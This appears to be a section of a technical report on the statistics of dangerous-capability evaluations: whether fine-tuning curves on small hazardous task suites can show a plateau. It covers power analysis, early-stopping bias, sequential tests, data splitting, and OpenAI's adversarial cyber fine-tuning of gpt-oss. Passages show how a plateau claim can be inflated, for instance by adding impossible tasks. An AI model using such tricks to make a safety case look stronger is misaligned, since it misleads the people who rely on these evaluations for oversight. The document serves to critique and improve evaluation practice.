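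Each model's average score over all 134 tasks followed a logistic curve in log time, with the ceiling left as a free parameter. R², the share of the variation the curve accounts for, was at least 0.997 for every model. Zhu and colleagues then fitted only the first 6.5 hours and forecast the rest. The typical error was below 1 point for all five models. This is a good result, but the forecast covered less than one doubling of time, and the average scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between 6 and 12 hours.

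Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, used some of the same data plus another benchmark, for 71 tasks in all. They fitted logistic curves that also drew on the models' scores on 29 other benchmarks. Their formula has no adjustable ceiling, so any rising curve tends towards 100%. They fitted it to the early part of each run, such as the first 8 of 12 hours, and forecast the average score in each of ten task categories.

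Their typical error was 2.31 points, compared with 2.52 for separate logistic curves for each model and 3.10 for assuming that the score would stay at its last value. The forecast that assumed a plateau was therefore less than 1 point worse, even though average scores rose in every category during every interval. An accurate forecast over such a short range is poor evidence about a plateau.

The two studies also show that such forecasts reveal little about the ceiling. Both formulas gave useful forecasts a few hours ahead, although one estimates the ceiling from the data and the other always tends to 100%. Zhu and colleagues caution that their fitted ceiling describes the range they observed and may not be an absolute limit. In relative terms, the longest of these forecasts was Khatri and colleagues' extension to 2.8 times the effort used in the fit, whereas the developer who wants to know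 about 256,000 examples needs to extrapolate to eight times.

### From 134 tasks to 40

Zhu and colleagues found that the error of the logistic fit fell steadily as they averaged more tasks, from one up to all 134. Curves for single tasks were irregular, often with long flat stretches followed by sudden jumps. This weakens any argument by a developer that an R² of 0.997 shows that effort curves follow a known law, which can then be applied to a hazardous task suite.

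Their explanation treats a task's score as many small units, each of which becomes easier to gain once the agent has gained related ones. If x is the share of units gained, growth is proportional to x, which supplies useful experience, and to 1 − x, which is what remains to be gained:

dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

The solution is the logistic curve in log time. A task's curve stays jagged if the task has only a few large units, and a pass/fail task has only one. The average over many tasks becomes smooth if their jumps are largely independent, but this average follows a single logistic curve only if the tasks also reach their halfway points at similar times and progress at similar speeds.

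A dangerous-capability suite could easily break that last condition. Suppose 14 of the 40 invented tasks need a skill that the model learns early, and the other 26 need a skill that it learns only after 100,000 examples. The score would level off at 35% and later rise again. A logistic curve fitted to the first six checkpoints would fit them almost perfectly and put the ceiling near 35%.

Noise is the other obstacle. Zhu and colleagues compared four S-shaped formulas and a straight line in log time on their averaged curves. The S-shaped formulas had typical errors of 0.39 to 0.40 points, so even 134 tasks were barely enough to tell them apart. The straight line's error was 0.72 points. Zhu and colleagues could tell that the curve bent because their averages were smooth enough to reveal a difference of a third of a point.

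On the invented suite, random variation between attempts alone gives each score a standard error of 5.1 points, even if the developer cares only about those 40 tasks. Khatri and colleagues made 16,000 attempts per data point, which kept this error to at most about 0.4 points. Reducing it to 0.4 points on the invented suite would take about 6,600 attempts per checkpoint instead of 40, or roughly 164 attempts at every task.

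## Statistical power with a few dozen tasks

Before training begins, a developer can calculate the power of a test on 40 tasks, which is its chance of detecting real growth of a given size. The minimum detectable gain is the smallest true gain that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. A typical machine-translation test set has about 2,000 examples, far more than a dangerous-capability suite. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated that a test set of that size would detect a one-point gain in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, about 75% of the time.

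### Detecting a rise

Suppose the model's true score rises from 35% to 45% over one doubling of effort, and each checkpoint attempts its own separate set of n tasks, once each. The observed difference between the two scores then has variance V/n, where

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.2275 + 0.2475 = 0.475.

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the rise significant if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Since the observed difference varies around the true gain δ,

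power = Φ(δ / √(V/n) − 1.96),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 40 tasks per checkpoint the standard error is 10.9 points and the power is Φ(−1.04), or about 15%. The developer would miss a ten-point rise about six times in seven. A one-sided test would raise the power only to 23%.

For 80% power, the true gain has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold for significance, so δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(V/n). Solving for n gives the sample-size formula:

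n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ².

Detecting the rise from 35% to 45% takes about 370 tasks per checkpoint. If the developer has only 40, solving for δ gives a minimum detectable gain of about 30 points, so the model would have to go from 35% to 65% in a single doubling.

Halving the gain you want to detect quadruples the number of tasks needed. The starting score matters too, because pass/fail results vary most near 50%. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives an example from surgery in which detecting a rise in repeat operations from 5% to 10% takes 433 patients per group. Detecting a rise of the same size from 35% to 40% would take about 1,470 per group.

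*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to score language models, gives the common advice to declare a difference only when the two intervals do not overlap. With 40 separate tasks per checkpoint and ordinary 95% intervals, this rule would cut the power from 15% to about 3%.

### Comparing the same tasks

The developer gets more power by giving both checkpoints the same tasks. Suppose 20% of the tasks change outcome, 15% from fail to pass and 5% from pass to fail. The variance of the difference on one task is then 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 instead of 0.475. Power with 40 tasks rises to about 31%, and 80% power requires about 150 tasks.

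Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed more when fewer tasks change result. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the limits for these paired tests. For a rise from 35% to 45%, at least 10% of tasks must change, and 48.5% would change if the two sets of results were unrelated. The number of tasks needed therefore ranges from about 70 when 10% change to 370 when 48.5% change, which is the same as without pairing.

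Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests it was close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. At a score of 35%, this means about 23% of tasks would change result even without true growth. Assuming 20% is therefore slightly optimistic, although two checkpoints from one run may be more alike than two different models.

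The formula is also optimistic for so few tasks. The usual test for paired pass/fail data, the McNemar test, uses only the tasks whose result changes, and the developer would expect only eight of those. The exact version calculates how often chance would split the changes at least this unevenly if gains and losses were equally likely. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The exact test is meant to give a false finding at most 5% of the time, but it averaged only 2%, and this excess caution makes it less powerful. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-finding rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

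In the example with 40 tasks, the exact test has about 17% power and the mid-p test about 26%. Chandrahas's package uses the exact test whenever fewer than 25 tasks change, so a developer with a small suite should calculate the mid-p value separately.

### Showing that growth is negligible

To report a plateau, the developer needs an upper bound on growth that is below the margin m. If true growth is zero, the same reasoning gives

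n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × V / m².

With a 5-point margin and different tasks for each checkpoint, V is 0.455 and the developer needs about 1,125 tasks per checkpoint. If both checkpoints attempt the same tasks and 15% of the tasks change outcome, as in the invented example, V is 0.15 and the developer needs only about 370.

| Aim, with 80% power | Separate tasks, per checkpoint | Same tasks at both checkpoints |
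|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 35% to 45% | 370 | 150 (if 20% change) |
| Rule out growth of 5 points when there is none | 1,125 | 370 (if 15% change) |
| Also rule out a fall of 5 points | 1,560 | 515 |
| Rule out growth of 5 points when the true growth is 2 | 3,160 | 1,030 |

Showing flatness takes more tasks here because the margin is half the size of the rise. According to *Superiority and non-inferiority*, the calculations for detecting a difference and for excluding one of the same size are symmetrical, with nearly identical formulas. A developer could show flatness with fewer tasks by choosing a 10-point margin, but a model 15 points below the danger line could then cross it after two more doublings. Covering six doublings would require a 2.5-point margin and about 1,480 paired tasks.

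Zero growth is also the most favourable assumption. A model that gains 2 points per doubling still meets the developer's definition of a plateau, but that gain leaves only 3 points of room for noise in the test.

With 40 tasks, the formula gives about 20% power to rule out a 5-point rise. Nearly all of that power comes from cases in which the later checkpoint scores worse than the earlier one by chance. If the developer must also rule out a 5-point fall, the power is practically zero, because a 90% interval about 20 points wide cannot fit between −5 and +5.

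### How well very small benchmarks rank models

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used published results for several hundred models to test small subsets of four large, ordinary question-answering benchmarks. They checked whether subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. For each subset size, they reported the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy at which the subset ranked pairs correctly at least 80% of the time.

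With ten randomly chosen questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, models had to be 20 points apart to be ranked reliably. Methods that chose the questions carefully did better, but even the best needed a gap of 3 to 6.5 points, depending on the benchmark. With 25 questions from a harder version of MMLU, no method could reliably rank models less than 5 points apart, and about half of the pairs among 32 models of similar size were that close. With around 250 questions, all the methods could rank models 2 points apart, and random choice did about as well as the rest.

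These results make a plateau look easier to establish than it is. If the errors are roughly normal, ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true difference of only 0.84 standard errors, while getting a significant result with 80% power requires 2.80. A subset that can rank models 2 points apart with that accuracy therefore needs a difference of nearly 7 points to reach a significant result with 80% power. Correct rankings also don't show that a difference is below a margin.

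The careful selection methods would be hard to use on hazardous tasks because they choose from thousands of existing questions, and a developer with 40 tasks has no larger pool to select from. Yauney and colleagues also gave the methods results from up to 300 other models.

### More attempts and more training runs

Miller's version of the sample-size formula shows how much repeated attempts can help. With k attempts per task at both checkpoints, the variance becomes

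V = ω² + 2W/k,

where W is the attempt noise within a task and ω² measures how much the true change in success probability differs between tasks. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising k from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

For the invented model at 35%, W was 0.105, so two checkpoints with identical success probabilities would differ on 21% of tasks by chance. This is more than the 15% assumed above, and the plateau test would need about 520 tasks with one attempt each. If ω is zero, 40 tasks with 13 attempts each would be enough. Two checkpoints would then require 1,040 attempts, or 2,080 hours at two hours per attempt.

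The assumption about ω is fragile. For 80% power with a 5-point margin, the standard error can't exceed about 2 points. If training makes some tasks easier and others harder, and the changes in success probability have a standard deviation above about 13 points across tasks, 40 tasks can't reach that precision with any number of attempts. Restricting the claim to these exact 40 tasks avoids this limit, because ω then drops out of the standard error.

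Wang found that attempt noise usually exceeded task noise when models answered the same questions, which suggests that repeated attempts are worthwhile. On training curves for 500 software-repair tasks, the standard error from task noise was only about a sixth of that from attempt noise. Wang also found that averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints can substitute for repeated attempts and takes less compute. It increased the measured difference between two training runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. On an effort curve, this works only where neighbouring checkpoints perform alike, because averaging across checkpoints that are really improving blurs the growth the developer wants to measure.

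Running more attempts does not reduce the noise from the training run. Adding tasks doesn't either, because one random seed can affect many tasks at once. If growth over the last doubling varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, that variation alone is as much error as the test can tolerate at 80% power. A developer with a single run therefore could not reach 80% power for a claim about the method in general, even with a thousand tasks.

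Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of tasks. The developer would also have to measure how much runs vary, which differs from test to test. When Wang compared runs that differed only in their seed, one question-answering test gave more significant differences than chance would produce, and another gave fewer. An estimate of this variation from three or four runs is very rough.

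### Wider spacing and all the checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints further apart is often more effective than repeating attempts. If the developer compares 8,000 examples with 32,000, growth at the margin would add up to 10 points instead of 5, and ruling it out would take about 93 tasks instead of 370. Across three doublings, it would take about 41. These figures assume that 15% of tasks still change outcome, but more would probably change between checkpoints further apart. At 20%, three doublings would take about 55 tasks.

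Fitting a straight line to every checkpoint on the stretch adds little power over comparing only the first and last. With three evenly spaced checkpoints, the fitted slope is exactly half the difference between the first and last scores, so the middle score only helps to check that the line is straight. With four, the fit reduces the number of tasks needed from about 41 to 37. *artbin*, a program for planning medical trials, can calculate sample sizes for a trend across several groups. But its groups normally contain different patients, so its answers would be too high for checkpoints tested on the same tasks.

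In theory, 40 tasks could be enough if the score stays flat across four checkpoints, but the invented curve still rises by an average of 2.5 points per doubling from 4,000 to 32,000 examples. The upper bound on its slope is about 5.7 points per doubling, just above the margin. To get four checkpoints starting at 16,000, where the score levels off, the developer would have to train on up to 128,000 examples.

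Both methods assume that growth is steady over the stretch. The average overstates the latest growth if growth is slowing, which is a safe error for a plateau claim, but understates it if growth is speeding up. Neither method removes the noise from using a single training run or from uneven changes across tasks. The developer should choose the stretch in advance, since searching for the flattest part of the curve would make the bound too low.

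### Partial credit and task difficulty

A pass/fail result gives little information for a two-hour attempt. Wang argues that very hard tasks don't make up for this. One solution to an important open problem would be convincing, since a model is unlikely to find it by luck, but the evaluator should expect the model to fail, and an expected failure gives almost no information. Wang concludes that smaller and harder tests will probably have to extract more information from each task.

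One way to do this is to give partial credit for milestones. The evaluator could divide an intrusion task into finding the weakness, gaining access, obtaining higher privileges and reaching the target, with a quarter of the credit for each. If changes in these four milestones have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 37.5% and the plateau test needs about 230 paired tasks instead of 370. If the model always reaches all four or none, the variance doesn't fall. *Don't Pass@k* describes a Bayesian model for graded results. The model gives an average and an interval for any set of weights, and treats pass/fail scoring as a special case.

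Partial credit relies on the weights reflecting progress towards the harm. A model might gain credit steadily without completing an attack, or its partial credit might stay level while it starts to finish attacks it previously abandoned near the end. Partial credit also changes what the margin and danger line mean, so the developer has to set both again. It doesn't remove the noise from the choice of tasks or from the training run.

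Other methods reweight the passes and failures the developer already has. An item response model, which comes from educational testing, describes the chance of solving a task as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is the same for every task, the number of tasks solved already contains everything the results reveal about θ, so weighting adds nothing when every checkpoint attempts every task. If a varies, the model gives more weight to the tasks that separate models best.

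The developer would need results from many other models to estimate a and b, and few models will have attempted a secret suite of hazardous tasks. The method also assumes that one ability explains all the results and that tasks keep their relative difficulty. Fine-tuning on one type of attack could easily break both assumptions. Wang cites two earlier studies in which item response models worked poorly on language-model tests, and argues that a few questions can't give a reliable signal with so much attempt noise.

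Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that rescoring or combining the same results can't increase the evidence they contain. Milestones can help because they record more about each attempt, whereas an item response model can help only by using the existing results more efficiently or by adding information from elsewhere.

### Pooling related suites

A hierarchical model borrows information from other suites. Suppose the developer also has several related cyber suites, and assumes that true growth in each suite varies around a common average μ with standard deviation τ. The best estimate for the hazardous suite is then a weighted average of its own growth and μ, in which its own result gets the weight

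τ² / (τ² + SE²).

In the invented example, the observed growth is 0 with a standard error of 6.1 points. If μ is known to be 1 point and τ to be 3, the estimate becomes 0.8 points and the upper bound drops from 10 to about 5.2. However, about 80% of the weight in this estimate comes from the other suites. If they contain harmless programming exercises, the plateau claim is based mostly on results from those exercises.

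The developer must therefore justify assuming that the hazardous suite behaves like the others. This is hardest when the hazardous skill is unusual, and those cases matter most. Two or three related suites also provide little information about τ, so the result depends heavily on the prior. Arawjo describes models of this family as hard to fit to small evaluation data sets. If all the suites test the same training run, pooling does not remove the noise from that run either.

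*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used this kind of pooling to check whether shortened evaluations gave the same results as full ones. Its statistical model combined several comparisons into one estimate and pulled undecided results towards the average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applied a similar idea to repeated attempts by a single system, which can improve estimates such as the chance of at least one success in several tries. Those estimates would be useful if an attacker can retry, but they can't show how the system would do on tasks unlike those in the suite.

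### Tasks that never change

A suite of 40 tasks may contain far fewer that can reveal growth. In the invented example, results vary on only about 17 tasks, and the model always solves or never solves the rest. If the next checkpoint gets the same results on those other tasks, any measured difference between the checkpoints comes from the 17 or so that vary.

Kaur's calculations show why the unsolved tasks contribute so little. If a model would succeed 90% of the time under one hypothesis and 10% under another, a single failure is nine times as probable under the second hypothesis. If the success rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 failures in a row are only about 1.3 times as probable under the lower rate. A suite is therefore most informative when many of its tasks are just beyond the model's current ability.

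Tasks that never change can also make a plateau much too easy to claim. Suppose the developer adds 60 impossible tasks to the suite. Between the last two checkpoints, the model still gains three tasks and loses three, but now 6 of 100 tasks change instead of 6 of 40. The standard error falls from 6.1 to 2.4 points, and the upper bound on growth falls from 10 to about 4 points. The developer could now report a plateau with the same 5-point margin, although nobody has learned anything more about the model.

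Selecting tasks with pilot models before fine-tuning starts is safer than dropping the tasks that never changed and rescaling the margin and danger line to those that remain. A task that all six checkpoints failed in one attempt each may still have a success probability of up to 39%, by the exact bound for zero successes. Choosing tasks by whether they changed in the same data also exaggerates the amount of change. The developer should report how many of the selected tasks were solved by at least one checkpoint and failed by at least one other. It should also keep some harder tasks even if every pilot model fails them, because a skill that appears only after much more training would show up there first.

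## Stopping rules and repeated looks at the data

The calculations so far assume that the developer chose the checkpoints before training began. In practice, people often decide when to stop by watching the score. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the most common method is to stop once the error on held-out data has not fallen by more than some small amount for a set number of checks, called the patience. If an evaluator stops this way and then reports a plateau, the length of the observed curve depends on noise.

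### The patience rule

On an effort curve, a patience rule works like this:

1. Test the first checkpoint, record its score as the best so far, and set a counter to zero.
2. Train to the next checkpoint and test it.
3. If the new score is higher than the best so far, record it as the new best and reset the counter. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached the patience, or the training budget has run out, stop and keep the best checkpoint. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

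*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule in the same way and does not count a tie as an improvement. With a patience of one, the invented run therefore ends at 32,000 examples, when the model again solves 14 tasks.

To see how often noise triggers the rule, suppose that at 32,000 examples the model always solves 8 of the 40 tasks, solves another 12 half the time, and never solves the other 20. Its true score is 35%, and an average of six tasks change outcome between two tests, as in the invented results. Suppose also that each further doubling of effort makes one more task reliably solvable. That growth is within the developer's 5-point margin, but six doublings would reach the danger line.

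| Patience | Runs that stop before the sixth doubling, if the model is still improving | The same, if it has stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 62% | 96% |
| 3 | 21% | 73% |

With a patience of two, the rule is only about 1.5 times as likely to stop a flat run as a growing one, so a stop is weak evidence of a plateau. A patience of three raises the ratio to about 3.5, but if each checkpoint doubles the number of training examples, waiting for three more checkpoints means training on eight times as many.

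Faster growth is easier to detect. If the model gained two tasks per doubling, it would reach the danger line after three doublings. A patience of one would still end 52% of runs before the third doubling, but a patience of two would end only about 5%.

A lucky early score is particularly damaging because every later checkpoint has to beat it. In the slower-growth example, the model has about a 7% chance of solving 17 or more tasks at 32,000 examples. If it solves exactly 17, a patience of two ends the run after two more doublings about 75% of the time, compared with 18% overall. With a patience of one, a single unlucky checkpoint can end the run.

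The spacing of the checkpoints matters too. If the developer tests every 1,000 examples with a patience of 20 checkpoints, the waiting period covers more than four doublings of the number of examples after the first checkpoint, but only 0.7 of a doubling after 32,000 examples. The waiting period therefore shrinks on a logarithmic axis as training continues, so evaluators should state patience in doublings.

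Even a rule that waits a long time for improvement may stop a run too early. *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024) gives an example in which training stopped after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) without improvement. The run ended at epoch 70, and the model from epoch 50 was kept. When the limit was 40 epochs, the run continued to epoch 140 and reached a lower error at epoch 100. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) warns that large models can improve suddenly after a long period of stasis, and considers early stopping useful mostly for small data sets.

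### Two biases in opposite directions

Keeping the best of several checkpoints inflates the reported score. If three checkpoints all have a true score of 35% and the noise described above, the highest of their three scores averages 38.6%. With six checkpoints it averages 40.4%.

Stopping at the first flat stretch biases the estimate downward instead, because the evaluator never sees what more training would have achieved. Both biases appear in the slower-growth example when a patience of two ends the run after two doublings. The checkpoint kept in those runs, at 32,000 examples, has an average recorded score of 40%. That is 5 points above its true score but 10 points below what the model would reach after six doublings.

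An inflated score makes a model look more capable than it is, so a developer arguing that the model is below the danger line might tolerate it. But when a plateau claim measures growth from a checkpoint that scored high by chance, the growth comes out too low and the curve looks flatter than it is.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, distinguishes two measures of the inflation. One compares the winner's observed score with its own true score, and the other compares it with the true score of the best option, which may not have won. The second is closer to what an evaluator needs, because an attacker could keep whichever checkpoint worked best. On average, the highest observed score is at least as high as the best true score, so it is too high by either measure.

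Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured a similar effect when people search for a good prompt. They tested 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. This gap overstates the bias, because some prompts really were better than others and the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlisted prompts (a prompt that scored 5 points higher got only about 5% more weight).

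When they chose the winning prompt on some questions and scored it on others, its reported score fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points on average. Part of that drop may have occurred because they had fewer questions to choose with and so picked a worse prompt.

Apicella and colleagues compared early stopping, with a patience of 20 epochs, with completing the full training schedule and then choosing a checkpoint. They trained small networks on 26 tabular data sets and a larger one on two image data sets. For each run, they recorded how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score in the full schedule.

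In one typical setting on the tabular data, where accuracy determined the choice, the worst 5% of runs lost at least 10% of the best accuracy with the full schedule and at least 20% with early stopping. On images, they lost at least 1.8% and 3.0%. Luck inflates the best test score, but both methods are compared with the same score, so the extra loss comes from stopping early. Apicella and colleagues did not test language models.

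They also found that the best signal for choosing a checkpoint was often not the best one for deciding when to stop. For two of their three performance measures on the tabular data, stopping was more reliable when based on the loss on held-out data than on the performance measure itself. An evaluator could likewise try using held-out loss to decide when to stop and keep the task scores for the final test, though a pass/fail score can stay flat while the loss changes, and vice versa.

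### Fixing the schedule in advance

The simplest remedy is for the developer to decide before training where the run will end, which doublings to test for growth, how many attempts each task gets, and what margin counts as negligible. In its protocol, the AI Security Institute similarly asks researchers to choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study and report negative results as well as positive ones. The developer can save the checkpoints during training and test them only after saving the last one, so that nobody can stop the run because of an unlucky score.

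A schedule fixed in advance can still end too early, but its end point doesn't depend on noise, so a test for negligible growth keeps its stated error rate. However, the developer has to pay to run the whole schedule even if the early scores look flat.

Some developers will want to test for a plateau as they go. One way is to test after each new doubling and stop as soon as a test indicates a plateau. If each of six tests has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a plateau, the chance that at least one does so can approach 30%. Dividing the 5% equally between the six tests keeps the total below 5%, but it means setting the upper bound on growth 2.39 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.645.

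The other way is to keep the same two checkpoints and add tasks until the answer is clear. Each look then includes all the data from earlier looks, and medical statisticians have developed efficient methods for this situation.

### Group-sequential limits

In a group-sequential trial, researchers analyse the data after each batch of patients and can stop early. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 20 looks at the data and an ordinary test at each look. The false positive rate rose to between 13% and 15%, although each test was meant to have a rate of 2.5%.

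There are two classic corrections, both of which fix the number of looks, K, in advance. Pocock's method uses the same stricter limit at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's method is very strict at first and relaxes later. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives their limit at look j, in standard errors, as

c × √(K/j),

where c depends on K and on the permitted error rate. For five equal batches and a one-sided error rate of 5%, O'Brien and Fleming's limits are about 3.9, 2.8, 2.3, 2.0 and 1.75. Pocock's limit is about 2.1 every time.

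About 61% of published group-sequential trials use O'Brien-Fleming-type limits, according to *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026). These limits also suit a plateau claim, because they make it hard to stop the test after only a few tasks, and the final limit is only 6% wider than the limit for a single test. If the developer can't say when the looks will happen, an error-spending function can set each limit based on how much of the data has arrived.

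Medical researchers also stop trials for futility, when a worthwhile benefit has become implausible. Sokolova and Sokolov describe one such rule, which stops the trial once the upper bound on the benefit falls below the smallest difference that matters to patients. A developer who stops once the upper bound on growth falls below the margin uses the same rule.

### A confidence sequence

A confidence sequence lets the developer look after every task and stop at any time. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals CI₁, CI₂ and so on for which

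P(θₜ ∈ CIₜ for all t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Here θₜ is the true value after t observations and α is the permitted error rate. An ordinary interval makes this guarantee separately for each t. The key difference, *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, is that a confidence sequence puts "for all t" inside the probability statement. With probability at least 95%, a 95% confidence sequence contains θₜ at every look.

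The normal mixture, one of the versions in Howard and colleagues' paper, can be understood as a bet. Let S be the sum of the chance errors so far and v their accumulated variance.

1. For any number λ, imagine a gambler whose capital is exp(λS − λ²v/2). It starts at 1, and if the errors are normal, or no more prone to extremes, its expected value never rises above 1.
2. Average this capital over many values of λ, weighted by a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ. The expected value of the average never rises above 1 either.
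3. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that such capital has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α.
4. Set the averaged capital equal to 1/α and solve for S. The result is the limit

u(v) = √((v + ρ) × log((v + ρ)/(α²ρ))).

After t observations, the interval is the observed average plus or minus u(v)/t. The developer chooses ρ in advance to make the interval as narrow as possible at the expected sample size. At that size, a 95% interval extends about 3.0 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. With a hundred times as much data as planned, it extends 3.6 standard errors.

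The multiplier for the one-sided bound in a plateau test is at least about 2.76, instead of 1.645. The table compares the methods for a developer who tests both checkpoints on batches of 80 tasks, finds no growth at any look, and sees 15% of tasks change outcome. The sequence is narrowest at 240 tasks.

| Tasks so far | Single planned test | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
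| 80 | 7.1 points | 9.2 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| 160 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 240 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 320 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 400 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 |

With either group-sequential method, a developer could report growth below the 5-point margin at 320 tasks. The confidence sequence would need about 460, compared with about 160 for a single planned test. Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar disadvantage in their simulated trial with 20 looks, where a betting method valid at every look had 72.3% power and an O'Brien-Fleming-like rule had 86.1%. The betting method had more power when they monitored the data continuously. A developer who can plan five looks should therefore do so and use a group-sequential method.

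The table's last column is also too optimistic for small suites, because it treats the observed variance as if it were known. Howard and colleagues show in simulations that this shortcut does not guarantee coverage. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) justifies a similar calculation for large samples. For a strict guarantee with the normal mixture, the developer would have to allow for a variance of 1 in each paired difference, instead of 0.15. With 40 tasks and no observed growth, the strict upper bound is about 44 points, compared with 17 for the approximate one.

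Researchers have begun to use confidence sequences to shorten ordinary benchmarks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to decide which question to ask next, but a secret hazardous suite may have no earlier answers to use. *CELEUS* (2026) divides the permitted error between two sources, the tasks in the pool the model has not yet attempted and the difference between the pool and the wider population of tasks. Running all 40 hazardous tasks removes the first source of error, but neither that nor more looks at the data can reduce the second.

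### Separate data sets and a suite of 40 tasks

Even a perfect stopping rule doesn't help if the developer has already used the test tasks to improve prompts and training settings. In July 2026, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published guidance on this problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* describes tuning on the data used for the final results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no tasks in common:

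- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final result only.

On a suite of 40 tasks, this leaves 8 to 12 for the final evaluation, so each task is worth 8 to 12.5 points. If 15% of tasks changed outcome between two checkpoints but the score stayed the same, the upper bound on growth would be 18 to 23 points per doubling. With ten tasks, a model whose true score was at the 50% danger line would solve three or fewer about 17% of the time.

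A footnote in the guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that what typically matters is "the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set". It gives the example of a very large set of items, where the tuning set would not need 70–80% of them. The guidance does not say what to do when there are too few items for both purposes, though elsewhere it advises evaluators to use power analysis to choose the number of items. It leaves agentic evaluations out of its scope but notes that its practices apply to many of them.

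In the invented suite, holding back 30 of the 40 tasks can easily do more harm by reducing power than good by preventing bias. It doubles the standard error of a 35% score, from 7.5 to 15 points. Choosing the best of three equally good checkpoints on the same tasks used to score them inflates the score by about 3.6 points, so holding back the 30 tasks would not be worthwhile if that choice were the only reuse of the data.

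Other kinds of reuse are harder to quantify. A team may try dozens of prompts and read every failed attempt, and no formula can measure how much this raises the final score. Repeated splitting, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, doesn't solve this problem either. They randomly divide the items in half ten times, weight the candidates by their scores on one half, score them on the other, and average the results. This uses every item for both weighting and scoring, but it corrects only for the mechanical choice between finished candidates, and its theory assumes many items.

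A developer with 40 hazardous tasks would do better to tune on other material, such as public cyber challenges or harmless tasks with a similar format, and keep nearly all of the hazardous tasks for evaluation. A fixed training schedule also helps, because the developer then doesn't need hazardous tasks to decide when to stop training. The harmless tasks may not reveal every fault that matters on the hazardous ones, so the developer would still want to set aside a few of the 40 for exploration. Setting aside five would raise the upper bound on growth in the invented example from 10 to about 11 points per doubling.

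## Published fine-tuning curves for hazardous capabilities

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model on hazardous tasks, using separate sets of cybersecurity tasks for training, deciding when to stop, and final testing (Wallace et al., ICLR 2026). The researchers had far more money and computation than most evaluators, but their final results were still mostly before-and-after comparisons, which can't establish a plateau.

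### OpenAI's cybersecurity run

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement-learning infrastructure, the ability to collect hazardous training data and a seven-figure dollar compute budget. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers played this role themselves, using OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods on a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model.

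The researchers' cyber tasks were public challenges from capture-the-flag competitions. They trained the model on 264 challenges from the high-school, collegiate and uncategorized sets. For the final test, they held out the professional challenges and five emulated networks, four rated easy and one medium. They used another public benchmark, Cybench, for early stopping, after removing its challenges that overlapped with their other sets. Because the model could browse the web, they blocked sites that contained solutions, and they saw no cheating.

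After training, the score on the professional challenges was slightly higher, but within the confidence interval of the original model's score. Without hints, every model scored 0% on the networks, including o3, the OpenAI model used for comparison. With only five networks, this result is compatible with a true success rate of nearly one half.

Wallace and colleagues based their case for releasing gpt-oss on the fine-tuned model scoring below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of cyber risk. They did not claim a plateau, and their argument doesn't require one, but it assumes that an attacker could not raise gpt-oss past o3 with more or better fine-tuning. They also called it unsurprising that cyber-specific training "does not significantly improve performance", which is easy to misread as evidence that the training has no effect.

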